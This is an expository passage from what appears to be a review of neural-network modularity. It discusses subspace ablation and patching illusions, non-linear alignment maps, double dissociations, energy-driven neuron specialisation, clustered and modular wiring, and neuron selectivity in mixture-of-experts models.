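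In the image experiments, both blocks remained selective across a wide range of sizes, provided that neither took up more than about 40% of the dimensions. Most condition numbers were moderate, but some were around 10,000. In a layer with two neurons, a condition number that high would mean two directions about a hundredth of a degree apart, and an error of 0.1 in one neuron could change a reading by 500. In a large layer, the extreme stretching may affect only directions that neither block needs. The blocks also separated across a wide range of condition numbers, so the extreme cases don't account for the overall result.

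For the recurrent networks, choosing which version of a transformation to keep is a smaller concern. Keeping the version that most damaged the intended tasks makes those losses look somewhat larger. But the estimate used to choose ignored damage to the other task, so it did not favour versions that spared that task.

### Directions that matter only when researchers change them

A subspace can affect behaviour in an experiment even though the network doesn't normally use it. Makelov, Lange and Nanda demonstrated this in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) with activation patching, which swaps in activations from another input. Han and colleagues also used this method.

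The paper's simplest example is a network with three hidden neurons that copies its input x to its output. The activations (h₁, h₂, h₃) are (x, 0, x), and the output is 2h₂ + h₃. Neuron 1 matches the input but has no connection to the output. Neuron 2 is connected to the output but dormant, meaning its activation is always zero. The output therefore comes entirely from neuron 3.

We can now patch the direction that mixes neurons 1 and 2 equally. If x = 1, the activations are (1, 0, 1). Patching this direction with its value from a run where x = 5 changes them to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Patching neuron 3 would give the same output, although the direction doesn't include neuron 3. Of neurons 1 and 2, only neuron 1 differs between the runs, but the patch puts half of that difference into neuron 2, where it can affect the output.

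Ablation has the same problem. If x = 5, removing the direction changes (5, 0, 5) to (2.5, −2.5, 5), and the output falls to −5 + 5 = 0. Neuron 3 still has its original value of 5, so the fall in output doesn't show that the direction carried the input to the output.

Oblique splits make this mistake easier. Orthogonal removal measures and subtracts activity along the same direction, whereas oblique removal can measure along one direction and subtract along another. For instance, it could measure neuron 1 alone and subtract h₁ × (1, 0.5, 0), which leaves (0, −2.5, 5) and again gives an output of zero.

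Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small. In the task about Mary and John that Chen and colleagues also studied, the model uses information about whether the repeated name came first or second. Earlier work had found that the feed-forward part of layer 8 contributes little to this task. Makelov and colleagues still searched it with distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that patching it has the intended effect. They also searched the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name. A reduction above 100% means that the model preferred the wrong name on average.

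| Patched activity | Feed-forward layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Direction found by the search | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Same direction, without the part that later components ignore | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All activations | −8% | 123.6% |

The direction in the feed-forward layer lost most of its effect without the part that could not influence the layer's output. Such parts are easy to find because the layer has 3,072 neurons but only 768 outputs, which leaves at least 2,304 dimensions with no effect on the output. The search also found an effective direction when random matrices replaced the layer's weights. This is strong evidence that a patch can succeed even if training did not put the function in the layer.

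Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, objected to calling these directions illusions. They argued that the patches reveal real facts about the geometry of the network, and that the test for an illusion can reject a good explanation. In the network that copies its input, they applied the test to neuron 3, which everyone agrees carries the input to the output. Patching this neuron changes the output from 1 to 5, but when they removed the part of its direction that cannot affect the output and patched along the rest, the output rose only to 1.8.

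That figure depends on how we scale the part that remains. Wu and colleagues leave it shorter than the original direction and say that rescaling it to unit length would make the loss larger. In this network, rescaling instead restores the full output of 5. But it also gives 5 for the misleading mixture of neurons 1 and 2, so the test still doesn't distinguish the good direction from the bad one.

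Wu and colleagues also questioned the evidence from language models. Patching the direction in the feed-forward layer made GPT-2 choose the wrong name only 4.2% of the time, which they took to mean that the search had found nothing relevant. Makelov and colleagues prefer to measure how far patching shifts the model towards the wrong name, because several components may each contribute part of a signal. In a separate experiment on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues had trained and tested each direction on the same pair of facts, and Wu and colleagues pointed out that it might not work for any others. These objections are good reasons to doubt how common the problem is, but they don't account for the result with random weights.

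Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in bottlenecks such as the residual stream, which every signal has to pass through. The hidden state of a recurrent network is also a bottleneck, so Saha and colleagues' search is less likely to produce false modules than a search inside a feed-forward layer. The motion-colour task offers some extra protection because motion evidence is present even when the network has to report colour. A removal that pushed this evidence into a dormant direction would therefore probably disrupt colour decisions too.

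Anti and DM1 occur on separate trials, so they lack this protection. The motion-colour networks also contain directions that track the evidence but hardly affect accuracy. Such directions are one of the two things needed to produce a misleading subspace. Saha and colleagues could check for this problem by deleting the parts of each subspace that don't affect later activity and then repeating the ablations.

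### Maps with no limits

The sceptic's objection becomes a theorem if we allow non-linear transformations of any complexity. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, studied maps between a network's activity and the variables in an algorithm that might explain it. Their measure of success is how often swapping a variable's value between two inputs changes the network's output as the algorithm predicts. They proved that a perfect map exists between any network and any algorithm under five conditions:

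- The possible inputs are countable, as all finite pieces of text are.
- Every layer preserves all the information in the input.
- Some pattern of activity in each layer can produce each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to match the order of the algorithm's steps.
- The network performs the task correctly.

If a layer preserves all the information about the input, each input produces a different pattern of activity. A sufficiently complex map can then work like a lookup table. It can convert each pattern into the algorithm's variables, and convert altered variables back into activity that produces the required output. The network doesn't have to compute these variables, because the map supplies them.

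The theorem proves only that such a map exists, not that anyone could learn it from limited data, but the experiments show that learning one can be easy. Sutter and colleagues achieved perfect alignment on the task of choosing the right name with untrained language models of every size they tested, from 31 to 410 million parameters. In the largest model, their most complex map worked almost perfectly throughout training, although the model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 steps. Rotations came close to perfect alignment only once the model was fully trained.

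This doesn't refute Saha and colleagues, who allow only linear transformations and limit how much these can stretch the space. But the linear maps that Sutter and colleagues tested were all orthogonal, so their reassuring result for rotations may not extend to oblique splits. The results with shuffled labels are better evidence about oblique splits.

It is not obvious how flexible the search should be. Saha and colleagues suggest that ResNets represent style non-linearly. A non-linear search might therefore separate content from style in these models, but it might also do so if the models had no such division. Sutter and colleagues describe this as a dilemma, because restricting the map can hide real structure, but success is meaningless if the map is unrestricted.

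Sutter and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Méloux and others, which found that many algorithms can align with a single network. Some of this ambiguity is harmless for subspaces. For example, mixing the coordinates within one block changes each coordinate but not the effect of removing the whole block. It would be more worrying if two searches of the same network found different subspaces that worked equally well.

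### Double dissociations without modules

Psychologists debated a related problem long before researchers searched for subspaces. In *Double dissociation without modularity*, Plaut (1995) damaged an artificial network that read concrete words, such as "table", and abstract words, such as "truth". *Commentary on Thomas* explains why this produced a double dissociation. The network used feed-forward and recurrent connections to get from a word's spelling to its meaning. Concrete words had more features of meaning, so they relied more on the recurrent connections and less on the feed-forward ones. Damage to the feed-forward connections therefore hurt the reading of abstract words more, while damage to the recurrent connections hurt concrete words more.

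The network used both sets of connections for both kinds of word, so the usual inference of one module for each kind would be wrong. The two sets did contribute different things, but it would be a mistake to name them after the words on which performance fell most.

Plaut's argument only weakly challenges the motion-colour result. The deficits he reported were relative, whereas removing the motion subspace reduced accuracy about ten times as much on motion as on colour. If both tasks relied heavily on that subspace, we would expect a larger loss on colour. The argument is more relevant to Anti and DM1 in the tanh network, where the separation was less complete. The subspace for Anti might perform a step that both tasks use but Anti depends on more, in which case "Anti" would be the wrong name for it.

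*Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* describes a network with a single mechanism that still appeared to show double dissociations after damage. These were the extremes of a bell curve. If researchers damage a network in enough ways, some of the damage will by chance hurt one task more than the other, and some will do the reverse.

This kind of chance cannot easily explain the motion-colour result. Saha and colleagues tested 1,000 random transformations across their ten networks, and none matched the learned transformation for its network. Chance could more easily explain the result for Anti and DM1, because the paper reports the best score from many settings and no measure of variation between networks. Even so, the overlapping pairs show that picking the best setting is not enough to produce a high score.

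The cognitive scientist Nick Chater concluded that double dissociation, as an abstract principle, cannot reliably reveal cognitive structure, and that researchers must judge each case on its merits alongside other evidence.

### Whether searching over neurons avoids the problem

A search over neurons has less freedom than a search over subspaces because it can't change the axes. But there are more than 10²³ ways to choose 15 neurons from a layer of 256. Researchers also choose the threshold for calling a neuron specialised, the length of a list of top neurons or the number of modules. Nothing in the network determines these choices, as is clear from the different lengths of Han and colleagues' lists.

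Searches over neurons can also produce false modules, such as the random groups of neurons in T5 that passed Zhang and colleagues' test for word meanings. Makelov and colleagues mention earlier work in which the inputs that most activated a neuron suggested different functions on different datasets.

Neurons have one advantage in a layer with a privileged basis, because the architecture fixes the axes before researchers choose any tasks. They lose that advantage in a purely linear layer. Makelov and colleagues show that rotating the hidden layer of their copying network, and adjusting the weights to match, turns the misleading direction into a single neuron that appears to do all the copying, without changing the function the network computes.

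A search over subspaces is therefore more likely than a search over neurons to produce false modules, but less likely to miss modules that don't line up with neurons. Both searches need controls, and more flexible searches need stricter ones.

### Conditions for accepting a subspace

No single test rules out all of these errors. If a subspace meets the following conditions, we would have as much reason to call it a module as we would a group of neurons that passes a double dissociation.

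1. **Removal has selective effects.** The subspace should be one half of a double dissociation when researchers remove it from the running network on new inputs. The motion-colour subspaces meet this condition, but the image and language subspaces remain untested.
2. **The search can fail.** With the same freedom, it should find nothing when researchers shuffle the labels or choose functions that overlap. If the test measures stored information instead of behaviour, it should also fail on an untrained network.
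3. **The effect doesn't depend on dormant directions.** It should survive after researchers delete the parts of the subspace that later computation ignores. The activity that remains after a removal should also resemble activity that the network normally produces.
4. **Researchers set the limits in advance.** They should fix the type of transformation, the block sizes and the maximum condition number before the final test. If a permutation separates the functions as well as an oblique split does, there is no reason to prefer the oblique split.
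5. **Repeated searches agree.** Searches of the same network from different starting points should find nearly the same subspace. Saha and colleagues report how much their scores vary across ten motion-colour networks, but not whether repeated searches of one network find the same subspaces.
6. **Other functions survive.** Removing the subspace should spare functions that played no part in the search, such as the other nine tasks in the multitask networks.

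## When neurons line up with modules

In some networks, a list of neurons is enough to identify a module, while others require a subspace. Removing neurons separated Anti from DM1 in Saha and colleagues' softplus network (an index of 0.59) but not in their tanh network (0.00). Both networks apply a nonlinearity to each neuron separately, so a privileged basis can't fully explain the difference.

### What the nonlinearity fixes

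We can rotate a linear layer freely, as with word embeddings, because the next layer's weights can reverse the rotation. A ReLU prevents this. Suppose two neurons receive the values in the first column for three inputs. The last column shows the result of rotating those values by 45 degrees before applying the ReLU.

| Values received | ReLU | Rotation, then ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | (2, 1) | (0.71, 2.12) |
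| (2, 0) | (2, 0) | (1.41, 1.41) |
| (2, −1) | (2, 0) | (2.12, 0.71) |

The original second neuron outputs 1, 0 and 0. The three rotated outputs lie at equal intervals along a straight line, so any weighted sum of the two neurons' activations must also change in equal steps. It could be 1, 0, −1 but not 1, 0, 0, so no weights in the next layer can undo the rotation. We can still swap the two neurons, or double one neuron's activation and halve its outgoing weights, without changing what the network computes.

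The ReLU fixes the axes only where it changes a neuron's value, which happens when the neuron's input is negative. If both neurons received positive values for every input, the layer would behave like a linear one and we could rotate it freely.

Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, prove a theorem based on this idea. They call a ReLU neuron "used" if its input is positive for some of the task's inputs and negative for others, and its output affects the next layer. Suppose two networks solve the same task, and in each of two adjacent layers a linear map (plus a constant) converts one network's activity exactly into the other's. Then every used neuron in the earlier layer of the first network matches a single neuron in the second, apart from its scale. If the task requires at least 60 used neurons in a layer of 100, at least 60% of the layer's neurons have a match. Yamins and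 Nayebi conclude that hard tasks create privileged axes, and prove a similar result for softplus.

However, the theorem matches neurons in one network with neurons in another, and doesn't show that each neuron has a single function. Two networks could satisfy it perfectly even if both had a neuron that responded to a mixture of motion and colour. The nonlinearity makes the axes matter to the computation, but some other factor must favour giving each axis a single function.

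### When mixing costs more energy

One candidate is the cost of activity. Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Range, Not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, studied networks with two constraints borrowed from biology: neurons can't have negative activity, and activity uses energy. The network has to represent some variables, called sources, such as an animal's position and the location of a reward. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the sources plus a constant, and a linear readout must recover every source exactly. Among all such networks, the theory looks for the one with the lowest value of

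average of (sum of squared activities) + λ × (sum of squared weights)

Here λ sets how heavily the weights are penalised. Dorrell and colleagues call the best network modular if each of its neurons depends on at most one source. This definition makes specialised neurons necessary, so we can't use the theory to test whether modules require them, only to work out when to expect them.

The constants determine whether neurons line up with modules. A neuron that represents a single source ranging from −1 to 1 must add 1 to avoid going negative. A neuron that mixes sources must add enough to offset the lowest value its mixture reaches, which depends on whether the sources are low at the same time.

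Suppose the pair (s₁, s₂) takes eight equally likely values, (±1, ±t) and (±t, ±1). When t = 1, these values lie at the corners of a square, where both sources are extreme. As t shrinks, they move away from the corners. A modular code uses the neurons s₁ + 1 and s₂ + 1. A mixed code uses (s₁ + s₂)/√2 + c and (s₁ − s₂)/√2 + c, where c = (1 + t)/√2 is just large enough to keep both neurons non-negative. The weight penalty is the same for both codes, so we only need to compare their average activity energy.

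| t | Modular code | Mixed code |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 6.00 |
| 0.5 | 3.25 | 3.50 |
| 0.2 | 3.04 | 2.48 |
| 0 | 3.00 | 2.00 |

The modular code is cheaper if t is above about 0.41, and the mixed code is cheaper below that.

Dorrell and colleagues prove a general condition for any dataset. We first shift each source so that its average is zero and, if necessary, flip its sign so that its lowest value is no further from zero than its highest. With two sources, the best code is modular if and only if every pair of non-zero weights w₁ and w₂ satisfies

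(min[w₁s₁ + w₂s₂])² + 2w₁w₂⟨s₁s₂⟩ > (w₁ min s₁)² + (w₂ min s₂)²

The minima are over the dataset, and ⟨s₁s₂⟩ is the average product of the sources. In the example this average is zero, and as t shrinks the condition fails first for equal weights. With w₁ = w₂ = 1, the condition becomes (1 + t)² > 2. It holds for t = 0.5, where the left side is 2.25, and fails for t = 0.2, where the left side is 1.44.

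The sources don't have to be independent for neurons to specialise. At t = 0.5 the sources are never both extreme, but the best neurons still specialise. If every combination of extreme values does occur, the best code is modular however strongly the sources are correlated. A single data point can therefore determine whether the best code is modular, which Dorrell and colleagues confirmed by removing one point from a dataset. The code is this sensitive partly because the sources must be recovered perfectly. When they let the network accept some error in exchange for using less energy, very rare points no longer affected the code.

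The mixed code in the example still represents s₁ and s₂ along perpendicular directions, so an experimenter could remove either source without affecting the other. Dorrell and colleagues would call this network mixed, whereas Saha and colleagues would call it modular at the level of subspaces.

Non-linear networks followed the same broad pattern. In one experiment, a ReLU network was given an image with a single lit pixel and had to report which region the pixel was in and its position within that region. When all combinations of region and position occurred, and training penalised activity and weights, each hidden neuron represented only one of the two variables. Removing combinations from the corners of the range produced neurons that represented both, but removing those along the diagonal did not. Without the biological constraints, the neurons did not separate the variables at all.

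Grid cells fire at regularly spaced locations and help animals navigate. The theory may also explain why they responded differently to rewards in two experiments. In the first, they continued to represent only space, while in the second, their firing patterns warped towards the rewards. Dorrell and colleagues point out that every combination of position and reward was possible in the first experiment, but not in the second. In their simulations, neurons stayed specialised until the rewards had fixed positions in every room.

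Johnston and Fusi (2026) found in *When and why modular representations emerge* that artificial networks developed specialised groups of neurons for complex behaviour, such as context-dependent tasks, only when the input had few dimensions. They also describe when modules emerge as perpendicular subspaces instead.

### Why softplus and tanh networks might differ

Softplus neurons always have positive activity, but tanh neurons can have negative activity, so they don't need the constants. Without the constants, both codes in the example use 1 + t² energy, so aligning the code with neurons no longer takes less energy than aligning it with rotated directions. This could explain why neurons specialised in the softplus network and not in the tanh network.

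The argument works only if training discourages high activity. Even then, the linear theory may give the wrong prediction for Anti and DM1, because the two tasks occur on separate trials. If each task's variable stays in the middle of its range during the other task, the data resemble the example with t = 0. Mixed neurons then use less energy even when activity can't be negative. But a softplus network can almost silence a neuron during one task and use it in the other, which the linear theory doesn't account for. The network's specialisation may therefore depend more on this ability than on the energy saving in the theory.

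Tanh also differs from softplus in being flat at both ends, so increasing an already large input has almost no effect on the output. *Single-unit activations confer inductive biases for emergent circuit solutions to cognitive tasks* (Tolmachev and Engel, 2025) helps to separate the effect of this flatness from the effect of sign. It compares recurrent networks with ReLU, sigmoid and tanh neurons, all trained with a penalty on activity. A sigmoid is flat at both ends, like tanh, but its output is always between 0 and 1. On a task with motion and colour, the neurons and circuits of the sigmoid networks resembled those of the ReLU networks, while those of the tanh networks differed from both. This suggests that the sign of the activity matters more than the flat ends.

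The evidence is less clear on two simpler tasks, where sigmoid networks often differed as much from ReLU networks as from tanh networks. Some differences in the neurons' responses existed before training, although training increased them. Tolmachev and Engel compared simplified circuits and patterns of activity, but did not test whether removing groups of neurons caused double dissociations.

The networks' circuits suggest another reason why neuron ablations might fail in tanh networks. ReLU and sigmoid networks inhibited the units that represented the irrelevant stimulus, but tanh networks pushed those units to the flat top of the activation curve, where more input had no effect. Before the stimulus arrived, the positive activity of these units cancelled the negative activity of the relevant ones. Ablating a tanh neuron by changing its activity from 1 to zero would upset this kind of balance,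 whereas ablating a silent ReLU neuron has no effect because its activity is already zero.

Some of the damage that Saha and colleagues saw after removing tanh neurons could have the same cause. They could check this by setting each neuron to its average activity for the current task instead of to zero. They could also test the energy explanation by training their motion-colour networks again with ReLU neurons and a penalty on activity. If strong motion and strong colour evidence occur in all combinations, the theory predicts that neurons will specialise.

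### Specialised neurons in trained models

A network may develop selective neurons without needing them. In 2020, Matthew Leavitt and Ari Morcos tested this in image classifiers by changing how selective the neurons became during training. In *Selectivity considered harmful*, they measured a neuron's class selectivity as

(m − r) / (m + r)

where m is its average activity for its preferred class and r is its average activity for the other classes. A neuron that averages 3 for cats and 1 for everything else scores 0.5. They added the average score of all the neurons to the training objective, with an adjustable weight that could reward selectivity or penalise it.

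In ResNet18, trained on 64-by-64-pixel photographs, lowering the average selectivity score from 0.35 to 0.22 raised accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. Even at a score of 0.12, accuracy was no worse than in the normal network. In the smaller ResNet20, reducing selectivity by a factor of about 20 lowered accuracy by only about two percentage points. Rewarding selectivity did much more harm. Even the smallest reward tested lowered ResNet18's accuracy significantly, and the largest lowered it to about 25%.

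The networks might have passed this test by moving their selectivity from single neurons to mixtures of neurons. Leavitt and Morcos looked for the mixtures with the highest selectivity and found that penalising selective neurons also lowered this maximum, except in the last two convolutional layers, where it hardly changed.

These results show that a classifier can work well with much less selective neurons, but not that it can have modules without specialised neurons. Recognising cats and recognising cars are two parts of one task, and the experiments did not test whether either ability could be removed without the other. Mixtures of neurons also became less selective, so the networks were not simply replacing neuron-level modules with subspaces.

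Meta AI (2020) summarised follow-up work in which networks with less selective neurons were less affected by blur and noise but more vulnerable to images altered to fool them. Meta AI left open why networks learn selective neurons if they can work without them.

Later work suggests that the answer depends partly on how models are trained. Robinson and Bonner (2025), in *What governs the emergence of brain-like specialized neurons in artificial neural networks?*, used vision models to predict one person's brain responses to photographs. They kept only the neurons with the largest weights, refitted the prediction, and compared the result with that of the same procedure on randomly rotated activity. If a few neurons predict better than the same number of rotated axes, the relevant information is concentrated in those neurons.

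Researchers have found specialised neurons in several models, including transformers whose layers have no nonlinearity at the output, so these neurons don't require an elementwise nonlinearity there. "Specialised" here means useful for predicting brain activity, not causally specialised for one function. Transformers with the same architecture had more of these neurons if they had learned to match images with text, or had learned from images without labels, than if they had learned to classify labelled images.

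Robinson and Bonner did not test the cause, but they mention the optimiser, the procedure that updates the weights, as a leading explanation. Many optimisers scale each weight's step according to that weight's past gradients. Suppose the gradient for two weights is (3, 1). Ordinary gradient descent moves along this direction whichever axes we use. An optimiser that evens out the steps might move along (1, 1) instead. If we first rotated the axes so that one pointed along the gradient, the same optimiser would follow the gradient exactly. Training can therefore treat the neuron axes differently from other directions even in a layer where the architecture does not.

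Language models also develop specialised neurons without explicit pressure to save energy. Han and colleagues point out that the models' training objective doesn't penalise the number of active neurons. Their results suggest that saving energy isn't essential for specialisation, though it may still have contributed to it in brains. How much a network specialises seems to depend on a combination of its nonlinearity, data and training. Sparse routing may also produce cleaner neurons.

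### Modules from smoothly varying cells

Han and colleagues state that modules can emerge from non-modular components, and cite a model of grid cells in the brain by Mikail Khona, Sarthak Chandra and Ila Fiete (2025). Grid cells belong to a few distinct modules. Cells in the same module have the same spacing between their firing locations, and the spacing jumps from one module to the next, although the cells' physical properties can change gradually across the tissue.

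MIT News' *How nature organizes itself, from brain cells to ecosystems* reports that researchers showed a smooth gradient can produce sharply separated modules when nearby cells also compete, a mechanism they call peak selection. In a simplified version, two possible spacings compete at each position x along the tissue, with strengths 10 − x and 4 + x. Both strengths change smoothly, but the stronger spacing wins, so the spacing switches abruptly at x = 3. The researchers' model predicts that there may be no gene or cell property that jumps at the boundary between modules. It also predicts that a larger system will have larger modules, not more of them. *A geometric attractor mechanism for self-organization of entorhinal grid modules* (2018) had already described a related model, in which a smooth change in the reach of inhibition, combined with excitation along the same axis, produced discrete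 modules.

"Non-modular components" here means cells that don't fall into separate types before they interact. Once the modules have formed, each cell belongs to one module and has that module's spacing, so the cells have specialised. In Saha and colleagues' tanh network, by contrast, individual neurons remained mixed after training. The grid-cell model is evidence that modules can form from parts that aren't yet specialised, but it isn't evidence against the composition claim, which concerns the finished module.

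Dorrell and colleagues explain the same modules differently. In their theory, separate neurons represent different spacings because this is the most efficient code. Their theory addresses why modules would be useful, so it is compatible with the other explanation, which describes how they could form.

### The benefits of alignment

When modules line up with neurons, the next layer needs fewer connections. Suppose a layer of 1,000 neurons serves ten functions, each with 100 dimensions, and each function feeds 100 neurons of its own in the next layer. If the modules are sets of neurons, each function needs 100 × 100 connections, so all ten need 100,000. If every function is spread over the whole layer, each needs 1,000 × 100 connections, so all ten need a million. The saving matters most in a brain, where connections take up space and energy. A computer gains little if it multiplies full matrices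 instead of skipping the missing connections.

Lesions are also simpler, because an experimenter needs only a list of 15 neurons to remove a module made up of them. Removing a 15-dimensional oblique subspace from a layer of 256 neurons takes 7,680 numbers, which specify 15 directions for measuring the activity and 15 for subtracting it. The experimenter has to estimate these numbers, and errors in them can damage other functions. A list of neurons can also be wrong, but it requires far less estimation.

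Alignment also makes modules easier to discover, because researchers can examine neurons one at a time before they know which functions to look for. Han and colleagues could score millions of neurons for each task without learning a new set of axes. A specialised neuron can still be hard to recognise. Dorrell and colleagues trained a network to track three objects that tended to be close together, and each neuron represented only one of them. When they analysed the network as if they knew about only two of the objects, the neurons for the third appeared to respond to a mixture of the other two.

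## Modules imposed by wiring or routing

Engineers can also build modules into a network, either by limiting the connections between groups of neurons or by having a router send each token to only a few groups. Researchers then know where the boundaries are, but they still have to find out whether each module takes on a function of its own, and whether its individual neurons do.

### Training a network to form clusters

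Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, trained networks to concentrate their weights inside chosen clusters of neurons. They measured how well a layer's weights separate the clusters by its clusterability:

C = (sum of squared weights inside clusters) / (sum of all squared weights)

Suppose two input neurons feed two output neurons, and each cluster contains one input and one output neuron. If the weights inside the clusters are 3 and 2 and both weights between them are 1, then C = (9 + 4)/(9 + 4 + 1 + 1) = 0.87. Squaring makes one strong connection between clusters count for more than several weak ones. If the weights were unrelated to the clusters, C would be about 1/k for k clusters of equal size.

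Ordinary training produced little separation. An algorithm grouped neurons that had strong weights between them or whose weights had similar gradients during training. With two clusters in an image classifier, C was at most about 0.6, compared with 0.5 by chance. The pattern was similar in Pythia 70M.

They then made clusterability part of the training objective by minimising

loss = prediction error − λC

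where λ sets how strongly training favours separate clusters. (The sign of the second term differs between two sections of the paper, but the stated aim is to raise C.) Most experiments used four clusters and λ = 40. Clusters chosen by the algorithm had no lasting advantage over arbitrary ones, so the researchers simply divided each layer's neurons into four equal blocks. A small transformer trained on modular addition, which is addition that wraps around like the hours on a clock, solved the task completely even when its components had no interaction between clusters.

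The researchers used two kinds of ablation to test what the clusters did. They switched off one cluster to see whether the network needed it for a function, and switched off all the others to see whether that cluster was enough by itself. In a ten-class image classifier, one cluster was both necessary and sufficient for recognising trucks. Another mainly recognised ships but also helped with aeroplanes and birds, perhaps because all three have a pointed front.

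However, clusters in a network trained without the extra term also specialised in different classes. Adding the term therefore separated the clusters without making them more specialised, at least on this task.

In language models, the clusters hardly specialised with or without the extra term. Golechha and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma on chemistry questions and found that each cluster's contribution barely varied between categories of question. The clustered model also performed worse than the ordinary one.

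In GPT-2, the extra term made the clusters less interchangeable. In the ordinary model, three or four clusters could each predict many of the samples correctly with the others switched off. In the clustered model, usually only one or two could, and for about 80% of the samples no cluster could predict correctly alone. However, the researchers found no task that any cluster specialised in.

Golechha and colleagues suggest that the difference between image and language models may depend on whether their features are localised. Which functions are tested may also matter. Armstrong and colleagues could remove neurons for one language while sparing other languages, but they could not do the same for one academic subject. Categories of chemistry question resemble subjects more than languages, so a clustered model might show more specialisation if it were tested on English and Chinese.

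The training made circuits smaller. A circuit is the set of connections that remain after an automatic procedure removes those that don't contribute to recognising a class. On average, circuits in the ordinary image classifier had 61% more parameters than those in the clustered one. Fewer than 0.4% of the network's 271,424 parameters connected different clusters, so losing those connections alone can't explain the difference. A smaller circuit gives researchers fewer parts to examine, but it doesn't guarantee that any part has a function they can name.

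The researchers also argue that clusters reduce the number of features a layer can represent. The number of nearly perpendicular directions in a space can grow exponentially with its dimensions, so four separate 25-dimensional spaces have far fewer in total than one 100-dimensional space. But this comparison counts only directions that lie inside a single cluster. A later layer can still use a direction that combines neurons from several clusters, even when the weights between clusters have been removed. Clustered wiring could therefore produce a functional subspace that spans all the clusters, and ablating one cluster at a time would not isolate it.

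### How separate two modules must be

Béna and Goodman studied a simpler case in which each module had an obvious function. They connected two recurrent modules of 25 neurons and gave each an image of a different handwritten digit. The network had to output one of the digits if both were odd or both were even, and the other digit if one was odd and one was even. One way to solve this is for each module to recognise its own digit and send the other module a single bit indicating whether that digit is odd or even.

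The neurons inside each module were fully connected, but only a fraction p of the possible connections between modules existed. The researchers measured structural modularity by comparing the number of connections inside modules with the number expected if the same connections were placed at random. For two modules of this kind, the measure is

Q = (1 − p) / (2(1 + p))

Its maximum is 0.5, when no connections join the modules. The table shows how few connections between modules a high value allows.

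| Fraction of connections present | Connections in each direction | Q |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 625 | 0 |
| 0.5 | about 312 | 0.17 |
| 0.1 | about 62 | 0.41 |
| 0.01 | about 6 | 0.49 |
| 0.0016 | 1 | 0.498 |

Specialisation was still weak when Q exceeded 0.4, and rose sharply only near the maximum. Béna and Goodman had found a rise at even higher Q in an earlier version of the experiment, with 100 neurons in each module. On two of their three measures, specialisation began to increase only when Q was above 0.49, with less than 1% of the possible connections present. The third measure rose from the start, but only slightly until Q was about 0.4.

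One bit is enough for the task, but the training objective doesn't discourage the modules from exchanging more. With dozens of connections, one module can send the other the whole digit. Both modules then contain information about both digits, and neither is specialised even though most of the wiring is still inside the modules.

The measures of specialisation compare how strongly a module is related to its own digit and to the other digit. The earlier paper defines the score as (own − other)/(own + other). If a new readout trained on a module identifies the module's own digit 90% of the time and the other digit 30% of the time, the score is (0.9 − 0.3)/(0.9 + 0.3) = 0.5. In the later experiments, Béna and Goodman obtained the two values by training a new readout on each module, by training one readout on both modules and then removing a module from it, or by measuring how similar a module's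 activity stayed when one digit was fixed and the other varied.

All three methods mainly measure which information a module contains. The ablation, too, tests a readout that the researchers added rather than the network's performance on its original task. A module might hold information about the second digit that the network doesn't use there, so these measures could underestimate specialisation.

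Specialisation also depended on the inputs and the available resources. It disappeared when the two digits were usually the same, since recognising one then usually reveals the other. It was stronger when the modules received letters from two separate sets, because learning to recognise one set helps less with the other. When both modules received both digits, they specialised mainly if each was too small to recognise both alone. A narrow layer between the modules and the output also increased specialisation.

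The modules' specialisation could change within a single trial. With many connections, it collapsed as soon as the modules began to communicate. When one digit appeared before the other, both modules started to specialise in the digit that was present. A label such as "the module for the first digit" might therefore stop being accurate from one time step to the next.

Béna and Goodman did not test whether individual neurons specialised, but completely separating the modules and their inputs would force them to. If each module sees only one digit and no connections join the modules, every neuron can respond only to its own module's digit. A neuron may still respond to both threes and sevens, but only when they appear as that digit. If both modules receive both digits, separate wiring alone does not prevent a neuron from responding to both.

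When the modules exchange information, their neurons may become mixed, but each digit could still have its own subspace across both modules. Béna and Goodman acknowledge that measuring only the modules they built could miss specialised structures spread across both.

### Cleaner neurons inside experts

Routing separates functions by sending each token to only a few experts, so two experts in the same layer may never process the same text. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) investigated in *The Expert Strikes Back* whether this makes neurons less polysemantic than those in ordinary (dense) layers.

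K-sparse probing tests how well k neurons can detect a concept. For each neuron, the method compares the average activation on tokens that have the concept with the average on tokens that don't, and keeps the k neurons with the largest differences. For example, if one neuron averages 2.0 on tokens with the concept and 0.5 on the rest, and another averages 1.0 and 0.9, a probe with k = 1 uses the first. The method then trains a simple classifier on the chosen neurons and tests it on new tokens. If a classifier using one neuron works nearly as well as one using 64, the concept is probably concentrated in that neuron.

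The score is F1, which combines the share of the probe's detections that are correct with the share of true cases it finds. Suppose a probe finds 90 of 100 true cases but also flags 30 other tokens. Then 90 of its 120 detections (75%) are correct, so F1 is 2 × 0.75 × 0.9/(0.75 + 0.9) = 0.82.

Herbst and colleagues tested 12 models on 58 concepts, covering parts of speech, the typesetting language LaTeX, computer code and ordinary text. They searched every layer of each model, and every expert in the models that had them, and reported the best probe for each concept. Neurons in experts consistently scored higher than neurons in dense layers. The gap was largest at k = 1, where the experts' scores were often nearly perfect.

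Two further comparisons suggest that this depends on routing rather than model size. OLMoE, which uses about one billion of its seven billion parameters for each token, did better than a dense model from the same family that uses all seven billion. Models with sparser routing also tended to have cleaner neurons. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses 8 of its 128 experts for each token, scored higher than Mixtral, which uses a quarter of its experts. However, these models were trained separately, so they may differ in other ways that affect their neurons.

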